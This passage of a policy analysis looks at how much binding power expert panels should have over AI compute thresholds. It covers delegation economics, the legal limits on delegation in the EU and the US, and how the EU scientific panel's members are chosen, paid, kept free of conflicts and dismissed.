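Much of the evidence on AI thresholds is harder to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that regulators cannot independently confirm whether companies have disclosed all relevant training runs, or whether they have split a run across reporting boundaries to stay below a threshold. Experts may also have to judge whether an AI system would do better with more help from testers, and outsiders can't easily verify that judgement. The model fits these questions much better.

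#### Honesty and reputation

People are also more honest than the model predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played managers and workers who had to choose one of three projects. Only the worker knew which of four situations applied. In three situations both players preferred the same project, and in the fourth their preferences conflicted. The manager could either decide after listening to the worker or let the worker choose from some or all of the projects.

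Workers almost always told managers the truth when their interests agreed, and distorted it mainly when their interests conflicted. Their advice was therefore more informative than the simplest predictions suggested, and managers often kept the decision for themselves. When managers did delegate, they narrowed the worker's options as conflicts became more likely.

Restricting the worker's choice can raise the manager's expected payoff. If the conflict arises 40% of the time, a manager who allows all three projects can expect 60 points. One who excludes the worker's favourite in the conflict situation can expect 70, and one who allows only a single project can expect 64.

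An expert panel also has a reputation to protect, which is not part of the model because the model's experts advise only once. A panel that gives an opinion every six months will lose influence if its forecasts keep missing in the same direction. Reputation is a good check on forecasts such as the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, which anyone can later compare with the actual number, but a poor check on estimates of the risk of a catastrophe, because years without one could reflect either a good threshold or luck.

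However, poor feedback does not clearly favour either side. Alesina and Tabellini found that both officials and politicians make less effort when results depend more on luck.

#### Panels that disagree

The model treats the experts as one person. Members of a real panel have different biases, and some cancel out. Suppose five members have biases of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. If they vote between pairs of options, the member with the median bias decides, and the panel acts like a single expert with a bias of 0.1. Replacing the two members with negative biases by two with a bias of 0.3 would raise the panel's bias to 0.3. A range of views is therefore more important on a binding panel than on an advisory one.

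Opposing biases can also make advice more useful. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. For some levels of disagreement, this works better than delegating the decision to the junior. In a different model, Deimen and Szalay found that the informed party reported its conclusions honestly and the other party accepted them, so advice led to the same outcome as delegation. Dessein's result is therefore a useful starting point, but it does not hold in every organisation.

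#### Errors that do not cost the same

In the model, a threshold that is too high does no more harm than one that is too low by the same amount. For AI, the first error leaves dangerous AI models unexamined, while the second makes developers pay for unnecessary tests. If a legislature decides that the first error is w times as bad as the second, the best ceiling for experts who prefer high thresholds becomes 1 − b√w.

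If w is 4 and the bias is 0.1, the ceiling falls from 0.9 to 0.8, or from about 7.9 × 10^25 to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Choosing w is a value judgement for the legislature, but the calculation after that is simple.

#### Uncertainty about the odds

The executive in the standard model knows that every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely to be right. A real executive may have no idea of the odds. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, therefore looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. They found that, among fixed rules, full delegation is best for a bias of up to 0.5 and no delegation is best above that.

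This is consistent with the case for a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1 − b, the experts' largest possible error is b, the same as under full delegation, and the average loss is lower if the standard assumptions are roughly right.

He and colleagues could improve the worst case only by drawing some of the limits at random. At a bias of 0.3, this reduces the largest expected loss from 0.090 to about 0.081, a small gain for a rule that would be very hard to defend in parliament. Their best rule also lets the agent always choose a default but forbids the options just above it, and a law could do the same. A committee under a similar rule could keep the current threshold or raise it by at least, say, 50%. Experts who preferred only a slightly higher threshold would then often keep the current one.

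#### Secret information and outside pressure

The executive's own knowledge can reverse the result, making advice better than full delegation. Suppose secret intelligence would move the right threshold up or down by 0.15, a factor of about 1.4, with equal probability. Deciding without it adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the experts' average loss. At a bias of 0.1, the average loss is then 0.0325 under full delegation. It remains 0.031 under advice, because the executive can combine the advice with the intelligence. Sharing the intelligence with the experts, or letting the executive override them for stated security reasons, would be better still.

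Lobbying, by contrast, can strengthen the case for binding opinions. The model measures every outcome against what the executive wants, which may differ from what the public wants. Suppose companies have persuaded a minister to prefer a threshold 0.2 above the right one for the public, while the experts prefer one only 0.1 above it. If the minister decides with the experts' advice, the average loss to the public is 0.031 + 0.2², or about 0.071. If the experts decide, it is 0.010, about a seventh as much.

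This is the strongest form of the argument from commitment, but it does not hold if companies find it easier to influence the experts than the minister. In that case, binding power makes the problem worse.

### Binding power within statutory limits

The calculations support a law that gives experts the final say within a limited range. Legislators may not know whether the experts will want a higher or lower threshold than the public does, but they can set both a floor and a ceiling. In the standard model, if the experts' bias is b, a range from b to 1 − b is as good as the best one-sided limit, whether the bias is upward or downward. For a bias of 0.1, the range would be about 1.3 × 10^25 to 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

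To estimate the experts' bias, the government could give the experts and a group of legislators the same evidence about 20 hypothetical models and ask both groups which models should be subject to extra duties. If the experts consistently included models that the legislators left out, the government could estimate how far apart their preferred thresholds were. The estimate would be rough, and experts who knew its purpose could disguise their views, but it would still be better than assuming that they have no bias.

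The law should also set the experts' goal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that a panel regularly revise compute limits using broad capability tests. The limit would change when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. If that level took 10^26 FLOP last year and 4 × 10^25 this year, a committee following this rule could divide the threshold by 2.5. The proposal is part of a plan to pause development of the most powerful AI, but the same method would work for milder duties. The paper recommends a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and the legislature should decide how large it is.

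Limits can also go out of date. At the recent growth rate of training compute, a tenfold range could be entirely in the wrong place in under two years. The law should make the range expire after perhaps two years unless the legislature renews or changes it. Legislators would then have to reconsider the range regularly, but not vote on every adjustment.

Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different kind of limited power. The government would authorise private expert bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care, and certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models. Ball expects thresholds for individual models to become outdated quickly, even if they adjust over time, and would rather regulate the companies at the frontier.

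The experts' decision would therefore have direct legal effect, within conditions the government sets, although developers could choose whether to take part. Developers might seek out the most lenient body, as they might with California's independent verification organisations, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this.

### A different rule for each question

The four questions in a threshold decision differ in how technical they are, how easily others can check the answers, and how much they depend on value judgments. The same level of legal force is therefore unlikely to suit all of them.

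| Question | Suitable power for the experts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Follow-or-explain | The evidence is mostly open to checking, but the choice depends on the law's purpose |
| How to measure it | Binding, within a defined mandate | The work is technical, and companies have a large stake in details few voters notice |
| Where to put the line | Binding within a statutory range, if the law sets a clear goal; otherwise follow-or-explain | Experts know more than they can credibly communicate |
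| How much risk and cost to accept | Advice | The answer is a value judgement |

What to measure is partly a scientific question. Bommasani and colleagues say that a useful threshold must balance what deserves more scrutiny against what regulators can measure. Experts can show that one measure predicts dangerous abilities better than another, and outsiders can repeat much of that work. But the executive has to decide which dangers the law is mainly about, so the experts' opinion on what to measure should not bind the executive.

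A follow-or-explain duty resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the principal can overrule the agent but loses a lot by doing so. Suppose a minister counts the time and political trouble of an explanation as a loss of 3 points. The minister will accept an opinion that is 1 point worse than their own choice and reject one that is 5 points worse. The experts therefore prevail unless the disagreement is large. This works only if a poor explanation would harm the minister, for example because a court or a parliamentary committee will examine it.

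Rules on how to measure compute are the best candidate for binding power. Ministers rarely have strong views on which operations to count, but a company can save a lot of money if the rules leave out some of its training. The main danger is that a counting rule can indirectly change the threshold. For example, counting only the largest of several combined models can reduce the total tenfold. The law could therefore require the executive's approval for any counting rule that changes the total for a typical model by more than, say, a factor of 1.5.

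Expert opinion on where to set the threshold should bind only after the legislature has chosen a goal and a range. If the law requires only an "appropriate" threshold, a binding committee would have to decide how much danger the public must accept. Follow-or-explain is better in that case, and also when experts want a threshold outside the statutory range.

Elected politicians should decide how much risk to accept. A minister who accepts the experts' estimates but wants more safety, or lower costs, is not disputing anything the experts are specially qualified to judge, so even a duty to explain the decision would be misplaced.

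## Legal limits on binding the executive

A legislature that wants experts to decide how to count compute, or to choose a threshold within a range, must check that it can legally give them this power. The EU treaties and the US Constitution allow any kind of advice but restrict binding opinions. In the EU, experts can make binding decisions only under precise criteria, and they can't amend a law. In the US federal government, experts can have wider powers, but a politically accountable official must usually be able to dismiss them.

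### Who can change a threshold under the EU treaties

The EU treaties provide two main ways to delegate rule-making, and both give the power to the Commission. One is the delegated act, which can change only the non-essential parts of a law. Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) requires the law to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power. Only the Commission and the legislature, and not the scientific panel, can therefore change the compute threshold in the AI Act. For the same reason, the technical standards that the EU's financial authorities draft have no legal force until the Commission adopts them.

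A law that required the expert panel's consent before the Commission acts on the threshold would be legally risky. Article 290 lists two ways to control the Commission: Parliament or the Council can revoke the power, or object to a particular act. A lawyer could argue that these are only examples, because the article introduces them with the words "may be as follows". But the article also specifies the majority each institution needs, which suggests that the drafters meant the list to be complete.

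Article 291 gives the power to adopt implementing acts to the Commission or, in special cases, the Council, and leaves control of the Commission to the member states. For this reason, a committee of governments can block a draft implementing act, but a law probably couldn't give scientists the same veto.

In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on intercepting boats at the EU's sea borders because they involved political choices between conflicting interests, which only the legislature could make. Deciding how much danger from AI the public should accept looks like such a choice. It is less clear whether setting the compute threshold is one. Parliament and the Council treated the threshold as non-essential when they let the Commission change it, but a company could dispute that if the Commission changed it drastically.

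### Binding decisions by EU agencies

The EU can let an agency make binding decisions if the agency has little discretion. This rule goes back to *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two private bodies manage a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use judges can review against objective criteria. If the institution delegated wide discretion, the other body would be making policy for which the institution is responsible.

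In *Romano* (1981), the Court added that the Council could not empower a committee on migrant workers' social security to adopt acts with the force of law. Many lawyers concluded that agencies could not make general rules.

A dispute over short selling tested that view. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less, and a 2012 EU regulation lets the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict or ban the practice in an emergency. The United Kingdom argued that ESMA had too much discretion and that Articles 290 and 291 did not allow such a power. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) quotes the Court's Advocate General, who saw a need to balance the benefits of independent agencies against the danger of "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

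The UK lost. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), various conditions and criteria limit ESMA's discretion:

- ESMA can act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that national authorities have not adequately addressed.
- It must consider whether a measure would significantly reduce the threat, harm the efficiency of markets or encourage firms to exploit differences between national rules.
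- It can take only two kinds of measure, which Out-Law News reports the Court called "strictly confined". It can make traders disclose their positions, or it can restrict their trades.
- It must review each measure at least every three months.

The Court accepted that this power fitted neither Article 290 nor Article 291. It was part of a wider set of rules for financial emergencies, which call for technical expertise.

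Binding power within a statutory range could meet the same test. Legislators would have to remove the 10^25 FLOP figure from the AI Act and tell an EU agency to set the threshold between, say, 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. They would also need to give the agency a goal that judges can apply, such as covering 95% of models capable of defined cyberattacks. A law that asked only for an "appropriate" threshold would probably fail the test, because judges would have nothing to check the agency's choice against.

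Even a carefully written law would carry some legal risk, because a compute threshold, unlike ESMA's measures, is not temporary. The scientific panel would also have to become an agency or join one. At present it only gives opinions, and according to EUR-Lex, nobody can ask the Court to annul an opinion.

### The duty to answer scientific advice

Non-binding advice can have legal force in the EU. *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark banned it in January 1998, fearing that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. In July the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council still banned it across the EU in December, and Pfizer, the only producer, sued.

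The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld the ban. It reasoned that the scientists' opinion could not bind the Council because scientists have expertise but no political responsibility. However, an institution that disregards such an opinion must give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The court found that the Council had met this standard by relying on parts of the committee's analysis and on reports from other national and international bodies. It treated the level of risk acceptable to society as a separate question for the political institutions to decide.

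Suppose the scientific panel finds that models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can help amateurs make a dangerous virus, but the Commission still raises the threshold to 10^26. If the Commission says the panel's tests were flawed, it needs evidence of similar quality, such as its own evaluations. A letter from a trade association would not be enough. If it accepts the finding but considers the risk tolerable, it only needs to explain its choice, as with the US ozone limits.

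The Commission might try to avoid this duty by not asking the panel, since Article 51 of the AI Act doesn't require it to. *Alpharma*, decided the same day as *Pfizer*, makes that harder. The court held that institutions facing complex scientific questions may withdraw a product's authorisation without consulting the responsible committee only in exceptional circumstances and with other guarantees of scientific objectivity. It found that the Council had met these conditions when it banned another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc. The judgment concerned product authorisations rather than thresholds, but challengers could still cite it if the Commission changed a threshold without consulting its 60 experts.

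Under *Pfizer*, the panel's opinion therefore rises from step 1 on the scale of legal force almost to step 3, follow or explain, when the Commission changes the threshold against the panel's advice. This doesn't happen if the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, because a court then has no new act to examine.

Someone with the right to sue also has to bring the case. Member states, Parliament and the Council can challenge any change to the threshold. A developer could probably challenge a reduction that moved its model into the stricter tier. Members of the public probably couldn't challenge an increase, and the panel has no right to sue.

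### Suing the Commission for doing nothing

EU law has a separate remedy for inaction. A regulation on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria by 13 December 2013 for identifying endocrine disruptors, which are chemicals that interfere with hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, saying it first had to assess the economic impact. Sweden sued, with support from Parliament, the Council and several other member states.

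In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court ruled that the Commission had breached a clear, precise and unconditional duty to act by a deadline. The regulation did not require an impact assessment, and the deadline would still have applied if it had. The legislature had already balanced health against market interests, and the Commission could not change that balance.

In these cases the court can declare a failure to adopt rules unlawful, but it can't write the rules itself. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, more than 20 months after the judgment against it and nearly four years after the deadline.

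A similar action might be brought to force the Commission to update the compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. "Shall" creates a duty, so the argument has some basis. But the article sets no date, and someone has to judge when a change is necessary. Informed people disagree even on the direction of the change, as the opposite advice from Erben and colleagues and from Anthropic shows. Judges would probably leave that dispute to the Commission unless it had made an obvious error.

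The procedure also gives the Commission an easy defence. Before suing, a member state has to call on the Commission to act, and the Commission then has two months to define its position. If it replies that the 10^25 threshold still reflects the state of the art, that normally ends the failure to act, and the member state would have to challenge the refusal instead. An opinion from the panel could matter a great deal in that challenge, because the Commission might have to answer it with scientific reasons under *Pfizer*.

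A lawsuit today would probably fail. It would have a better chance if 50 of the panel's 60 members had written that the threshold was obsolete, and a much better one if the Act required a decision by a fixed date.

### Advice and delegation in US federal law

Congress can easily let an agency choose a threshold. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that a law giving an agency such discretion must contain an "intelligible principle", meaning it must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. The law in that case told the Commission to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications companies to subsidise services for rural areas, poor households, schools and others. The Court upheld it because "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum, and the law described the services in some detail. The Court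 has struck down laws for lacking an intelligible principle only twice, both times in 1935. A law requiring a threshold that covers models capable of certain defined harms would very probably meet this test.

Giving that choice to outside experts is harder. The Federal Advisory Committee Act limits advisory committees to giving advice unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. The President or a federal officer must decide what to do with the advice. An agency can set up a committee only with authority from Congress or the President, or with a published finding that the committee serves the public interest. The committee can't meet until its charter is filed.

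Congress can exempt a committee from the Act, as the text on GovInfo confirms. It can't exempt one from the Constitution.

#### A task force with binding recommendations

Making an expert body's advice binding can turn its members into "officers of the United States", who must be appointed under the Constitution's rules. This happened with the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose 16 volunteer experts rate medical services such as cancer screening. Their ratings were only advice until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover any service rated A or B at no cost to the patient. The members became officers because the law gave them significant government authority.

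The President must nominate "principal" officers, and the Senate must confirm them. A department head can appoint "inferior" officers alone if Congress allows it. Braidwood Management, a company that objected to the coverage rules, argued that the members were principal officers because they were "independent" under the law and nobody supervised them. That would have made their appointment by the Secretary of Health and Human Services unlawful.

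In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. The Secretary could dismiss task force members at will and had at least a year to block a rating before it bound insurers. The Court found these powers sufficient even though the Secretary couldn't order the task force to give a service an A rating.

Congress could design an AI panel in the same way. A panel in the Department of Commerce could lower a federal threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and the change would take effect after 60 days unless the Secretary of Commerce blocked it. The waiting period could probably be much shorter than a year, because the Court cared mainly about whether the Secretary of Health and Human Services had the discretion to review a decision. The law should explicitly give the Secretary of Commerce the power to block changes, because in *Braidwood*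 the majority had to infer that power from several older statutes, and the dissenters disputed that those statutes applied.

Such a panel would be at step 4 on the scale, since the Secretary could reject its proposal but not write another. In practice it would be weaker because, as the Court described, a secretary could ask for a different recommendation, dismiss the members who refused and ask their replacements.

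#### Protection from dismissal

Congress used to protect expert commissions by letting the President dismiss members only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. In 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving such a reason. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. The Constitution gives the President control of all these powers, so the President must be able to dismiss the people who exercise them.

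A board that set a compute threshold by regulation would be making binding rules, and its members would lose their protection from removal too. In earlier cases, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the protection and left the rest of the law in force. If Congress created a powerful, independent AI board, the board could therefore keep its powers but come under the President's control. Congress could prepare for this by specifying in the law that the board's decisions become advisory if a court removes the protection.

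Congress may be able to protect the members of a purely advisory panel from removal, since a panel with less power should be easier to protect. The Court noted that some bodies have only investigative and informative powers, but it did not decide whether Congress can protect their members.

The nearest American equivalent of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee is the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that on the same day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the for-cause removal protection of the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the institution's distinct history. *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), a law firm's article in the National Law Review, says the question is not finally settled. Either way, a new AI board could not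 claim the exception, because the exception rests on a tradition that began with the first national banks.

Congress still has some weaker tools, such as the quorum rules and larger majorities that the Congressional Research Service suggests. If a nine-member board needed six members present to act, a President who dismissed four could not get a new threshold from the other five. The President would have to nominate replacements, and the Senate could refuse to confirm them if the law required its consent. But the board could not respond to a sudden danger until it had six members again.

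*Slaughter* does not threaten the binding scientific findings in US drug control, because the President can dismiss both the department secretary who makes them and the Attorney General who receives them.

#### Private experts

Private bodies may recommend rules but not impose them. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

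*Consumers' Research* applied the same distinction to a private non-profit company that estimates how much the FCC's subsidies will cost. The challengers complained that the FCC approved the estimates almost automatically. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the estimates had no effect without the FCC's approval, and that this was enough however readily the FCC gave it. A high approval rate was also hard to interpret, because the company might discuss its figures with officials beforehand, or its task might be too narrow to cause disagreement. Rates of agreement between the FDA and its advisers are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

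A private group of AI experts could therefore draft a threshold for a federal agency to adopt. Letting the draft take effect whenever the agency did not respond for 30 days would be riskier. The FCC's figure does become final after 14 days without further action, but the Court accepted this because the FCC had already reviewed and published the figure.

The agency should also be able to change the draft. A federal appeals court struck down a horse-racing safety law in 2022 because the FTC could not rewrite rules that a private authority had proposed. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks.

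### Which limits apply to US states

Most of these federal limits don't apply to state boards. The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers committees that advise the President or federal agencies and officers, according to Counsel Stack's *5 U.S.C. § 1001*. *Braidwood* and *Slaughter* concern federal officers. The board in SB 1047 could therefore have vetoed California's thresholds without raising an issue under the Act or those cases.

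State constitutions also impose limits. California's courts let the legislature delegate details if it decides the fundamental policy and provides adequate safeguards. In *Marine Forests Society v. California Coastal Commission* (2005), the state's supreme court upheld the commission even though legislative leaders appointed two-thirds of its voting members. Legislative leaders would have appointed fewer than half the members of SB 1047's board. Their appointees to the coastal commission had fixed terms by the time of the judgment, but their appointees to the board would not have had them.

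Two federal limits apply to states, and both matter most when companies have seats on a board. One is the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which the Supreme Court used in 1928 to strike down a Seattle rule that let neighbours veto a home for elderly poor people. A law that let a few AI companies set the threshold for their rivals might be vulnerable on the same ground.

Antitrust law is the other limit. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed a federal antitrust case against North Carolina's dental board, which had driven non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business. The Court allowed it because practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats and the state did not actively supervise the board. A board with one industry seat out of nine, as in SB 1047, would be unlikely to face such a case.

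### What each step requires

| Step of legal force | EU | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice on request | Allowed; an institution that acts against it must give scientific reasons | Allowed under the Federal Advisory Committee Act |
| 2. Advice the executive must seek | Allowed, with the same duty to give reasons | Allowed if a statute or the President requires it |
| 3. Follow or explain | Allowed | Allowed if a statute requires reasons |
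| 4. Proposal the executive may only accept, return or reject | Doubtful, unless the Commission can eventually change the text | Allowed if an official can block the proposal; a private body's draft should also be open to changes |
| 5. Veto | Doubtful for scientists; allowed for member states over implementing acts | Allowed if the members are officers whom the President or a department head can dismiss; not for private bodies |
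| 6. Decision by the experts | Allowed for an agency with precise criteria and court review, but not to amend a law | Allowed if the President nominates the members, the Senate confirms them and the President can dismiss them |

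## Choosing the members and protecting them

If Congress gave an expert board binding power over a US compute threshold, it would have to let the President dismiss the board's members. The EU's scientific panel only advises, but the Commission appoints its members and can dismiss them or decline to renew their terms. Whoever makes these decisions can influence the experts' opinions long before they write them.

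### Size and expertise

The panel can have up to 60 members. The Commission sets the number for each term after consulting the AI Board, and it chose the maximum for the first term. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience, as well as expertise in at least one of eight fields, from testing models to measuring training compute.

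If every field had the same number of specialists on the EU panel, only seven or eight members would know compute measurement well, but the other 52 or so would have an equal vote on which operations to count. A committee that deals only with thresholds could be much smaller, with perhaps nine voting members who consult a larger pool of specialists. But a small committee is easier to capture, because a government needs only five friendly appointments to control a committee of nine, compared with 31 for the EU panel.

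### Ties to AI companies

The people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies that train them, and many outside researchers receive money from those companies or need access to their models. A committee that includes such people may favour the companies, but without them it can make large mistakes, such as the overestimates of Anthropic's compute that McCandlish described. A law can exclude people with ties to the companies, make them stand aside from particular decisions (recusal) or make them declare their ties (disclosure), and the EU uses all three methods.

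The EU's exclusion rule is narrow. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The draft rules went further and banned "financial or other interests" in a provider, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* that the final version differed significantly on conflicts of interest. Under the final rules, a member may own shares in an AI developer, or work in a university department that it funds, if the Commission finds no conflict.

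The disclosure requirement is broader. Applicants had to declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years, along with patents and the relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes the declarations of the people it appoints. The question on shares covers only holdings in one company that are worth more than €10,000 or carry at least 5% of the votes, so a member with €9,000 in each of five AI developers could answer "no".

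Officials who find a conflict can reject the applicant or keep a member out of particular discussions and votes. Recusals could make qualified alerts harder to pass, because an alert needs 31 votes regardless of how many members can take part. If 12 members had to stand aside from an alert about one company, the alert would need 31 of the other 48 votes, or about 65%. If 30 members had ties to the company, an alert would be impossible. The rules should require a majority of the members who are allowed to vote, which would be 25 of 48 in the first example.

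#### Evidence from medicines and food

US drug committees provide some of the best evidence on how conflicts of interest affect votes. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 FDA committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members stood aside. At the 76 meetings that voted on a specific drug, excluding the votes of members with conflicts would usually have made the result less favourable to the drug, but would never have changed the majority.

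Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied FDA advisory committee votes from 1997 to 2011 and found that voting varied with the type of tie members had to companies. An average member had a 52% chance of voting in favour of the company whose product was under review. The chance was 63% for members with financial ties only to that company, and 84% for those who sat on its advisory board but not on a competitor's. Members who also had ties to competitors showed no clear bias. Companies may pick advisers who already like their products, so the ties may not explain the whole difference.

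This last finding may not apply to AI thresholds. A vote for one company's drug can hurt its rivals, but a lower compute threshold can raise costs for all the large developers. An expert with ties to five of them could therefore be as biased as an expert with ties to one.

Disclosure alone is a weak remedy for conflicts of interest. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to $24, and the people they advised did not adjust for the bias enough.

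The European Food Safety Authority has moved towards excluding experts with industry ties. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that 59% of the authority's experts had financial ties to industry in 2013, and 46% in 2017. That year the authority introduced a two-year waiting period for people leaving regulated companies and limited industry money to a quarter of an expert's research budget.

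#### How strict to be with AI experts

ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues for avoiding even the appearance of a conflict of interest, and expects the EU to find enough excellent academics who have no conflict. It also warns that AI companies could get decisions overturned if they rest on advice that isn't impartial. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the EU's refusal to authorise a medicine for alcohol dependence because one of the experts involved had worked on a rival product.

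Zenner, by contrast, notes that the best researchers often have some ties to industry through grants or contracts to test models. He would accept this if enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group.

The panel the Commission chose is closer to Zenner's idea. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Such experience is valuable when the panel writes questions for OpenAI about its safety incidents. It is less clear that everyone with a recent link to a company should vote on an alert about that company.

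A reasonable compromise is to let people with close ties to AI companies give evidence but not vote. The panel can already hold hearings with outsiders, where company engineers could explain how they count compute. The members could then discuss the answers without the engineers. The panel would lose some expertise in that discussion, and the engineers might leave out whatever hurts their employer.

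### Nationality

The EU panel must have one to three nationals from each member state and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which also belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). At least four fifths of the members, or 48 of 60, must come from these 30 countries. The Commission may leave out a country that has no suitable applicant or whose inclusion would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

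Zenner criticised these quotas, which by his account the member states had obtained through comitology. He doubted that every country, including small ones such as Malta and Cyprus, had an expert ready for the work, and he urged the Commission to use the exceptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024) defends the quotas on the grounds that they prevent a few countries from dominating, leave about half the seats for other qualified people, including some from outside Europe, and still give Europeans a majority in votes.

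The European Commission's list of members contains 49 nationals of EU or EEA countries and 11 others, including two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every EU member state has at least one national on the panel, while Liechtenstein has none. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three.

Nobody outside the Commission can say whether the quotas kept out better candidates. They probably did less damage than Zenner feared, because they are based on citizenship, not residence. Only one of the three Italian members lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*. The other two work at Oxford and Cambridge. The upper limit may have done more harm than the lower one, since the Commission could not appoint a fourth German or French expert, however good.

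The quotas also do little to ensure a variety of views. Five members, including the chair, are current or former members of one research centre at the University of Cambridge, and they have five different nationalities. Ten belong to the same European research network, ELLIS, according to its own announcement (ELLIS, 2026). Neither fact suggests bias. But if a government wants its experts' errors to cancel out, limiting how many come from one institution or depend on one funder would help more than limiting how many share a nationality.

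### Terms, pay, chair and secretariat

Members serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. All current terms end around June 2028, so the Commission could then replace the entire panel without dismissing anyone. Members who want another term also have a reason not to displease the Commission.

Longer, non-renewable terms that end at different times would solve both problems. If a committee had nine members with six-year terms and three left every two years, a new government would need two to four years to appoint a majority. But an expert's knowledge of AI could be badly out of date by the sixth year.

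Members receive no pay for work the AI Office has not requested, which favours people with other income, including consultants who may want AI companies as clients. A fixed allowance of €500 a day for 20 days each year would cost €600,000 a year for all 60 members, who could spend those days on whatever they considered most urgent.

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation does not require the Commission to accept the panel's recommendation for chair. The Commission must consult the chair when it selects members for a task, so the choice of chair matters. Letting the panel elect its own chair would have almost no drawbacks.

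The secretariat also identifies and manages members' conflicts of interest. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, so it has a say in who is impartial enough to vote on alerts that the office will receive and may not welcome. There is no sign that the office has misused this role, but an outside ethics officer could take it over. A fully separate staff, like that of the UK's Climate Change Committee, would make the experts more independent but would be expensive for a panel that has met only a few times.

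### Dismissal

Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can dismiss members who lose their independence or break the confidentiality rules. The call for applications adds a vaguer ground, that a member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to the panel's deliberations. The Regulation has higher legal rank than the call, so a member dismissed only on that ground could challenge the decision. Neither text provides for a hearing or public reasons, although EU law gives people a general right to be heard before an institution takes a decision against them.

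#### David Nutt and the UK drugs council

In 2009 the psychiatrist David Nutt chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. British ministers had to consult the council before changing a drug's legal class but could ignore its advice. They had recently moved cannabis to a stricter class against its recommendation. In a lecture published that October, Nutt criticised the decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, saying that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Five other members resigned within two weeks.

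In March 2010 the government published principles for its dealings with scientific advisers. They protect academic freedom and advisers' right to discuss their research in public. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first. But the principles don't limit the grounds for dismissal. They also bar both sides from acting to "undermine mutual trust", and a minister could use that rule against another lecture like Nutt's. In 2011 Parliament removed the requirement that the council include members from particular professions, such as medicine and chemistry.

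#### The US vaccine advisers

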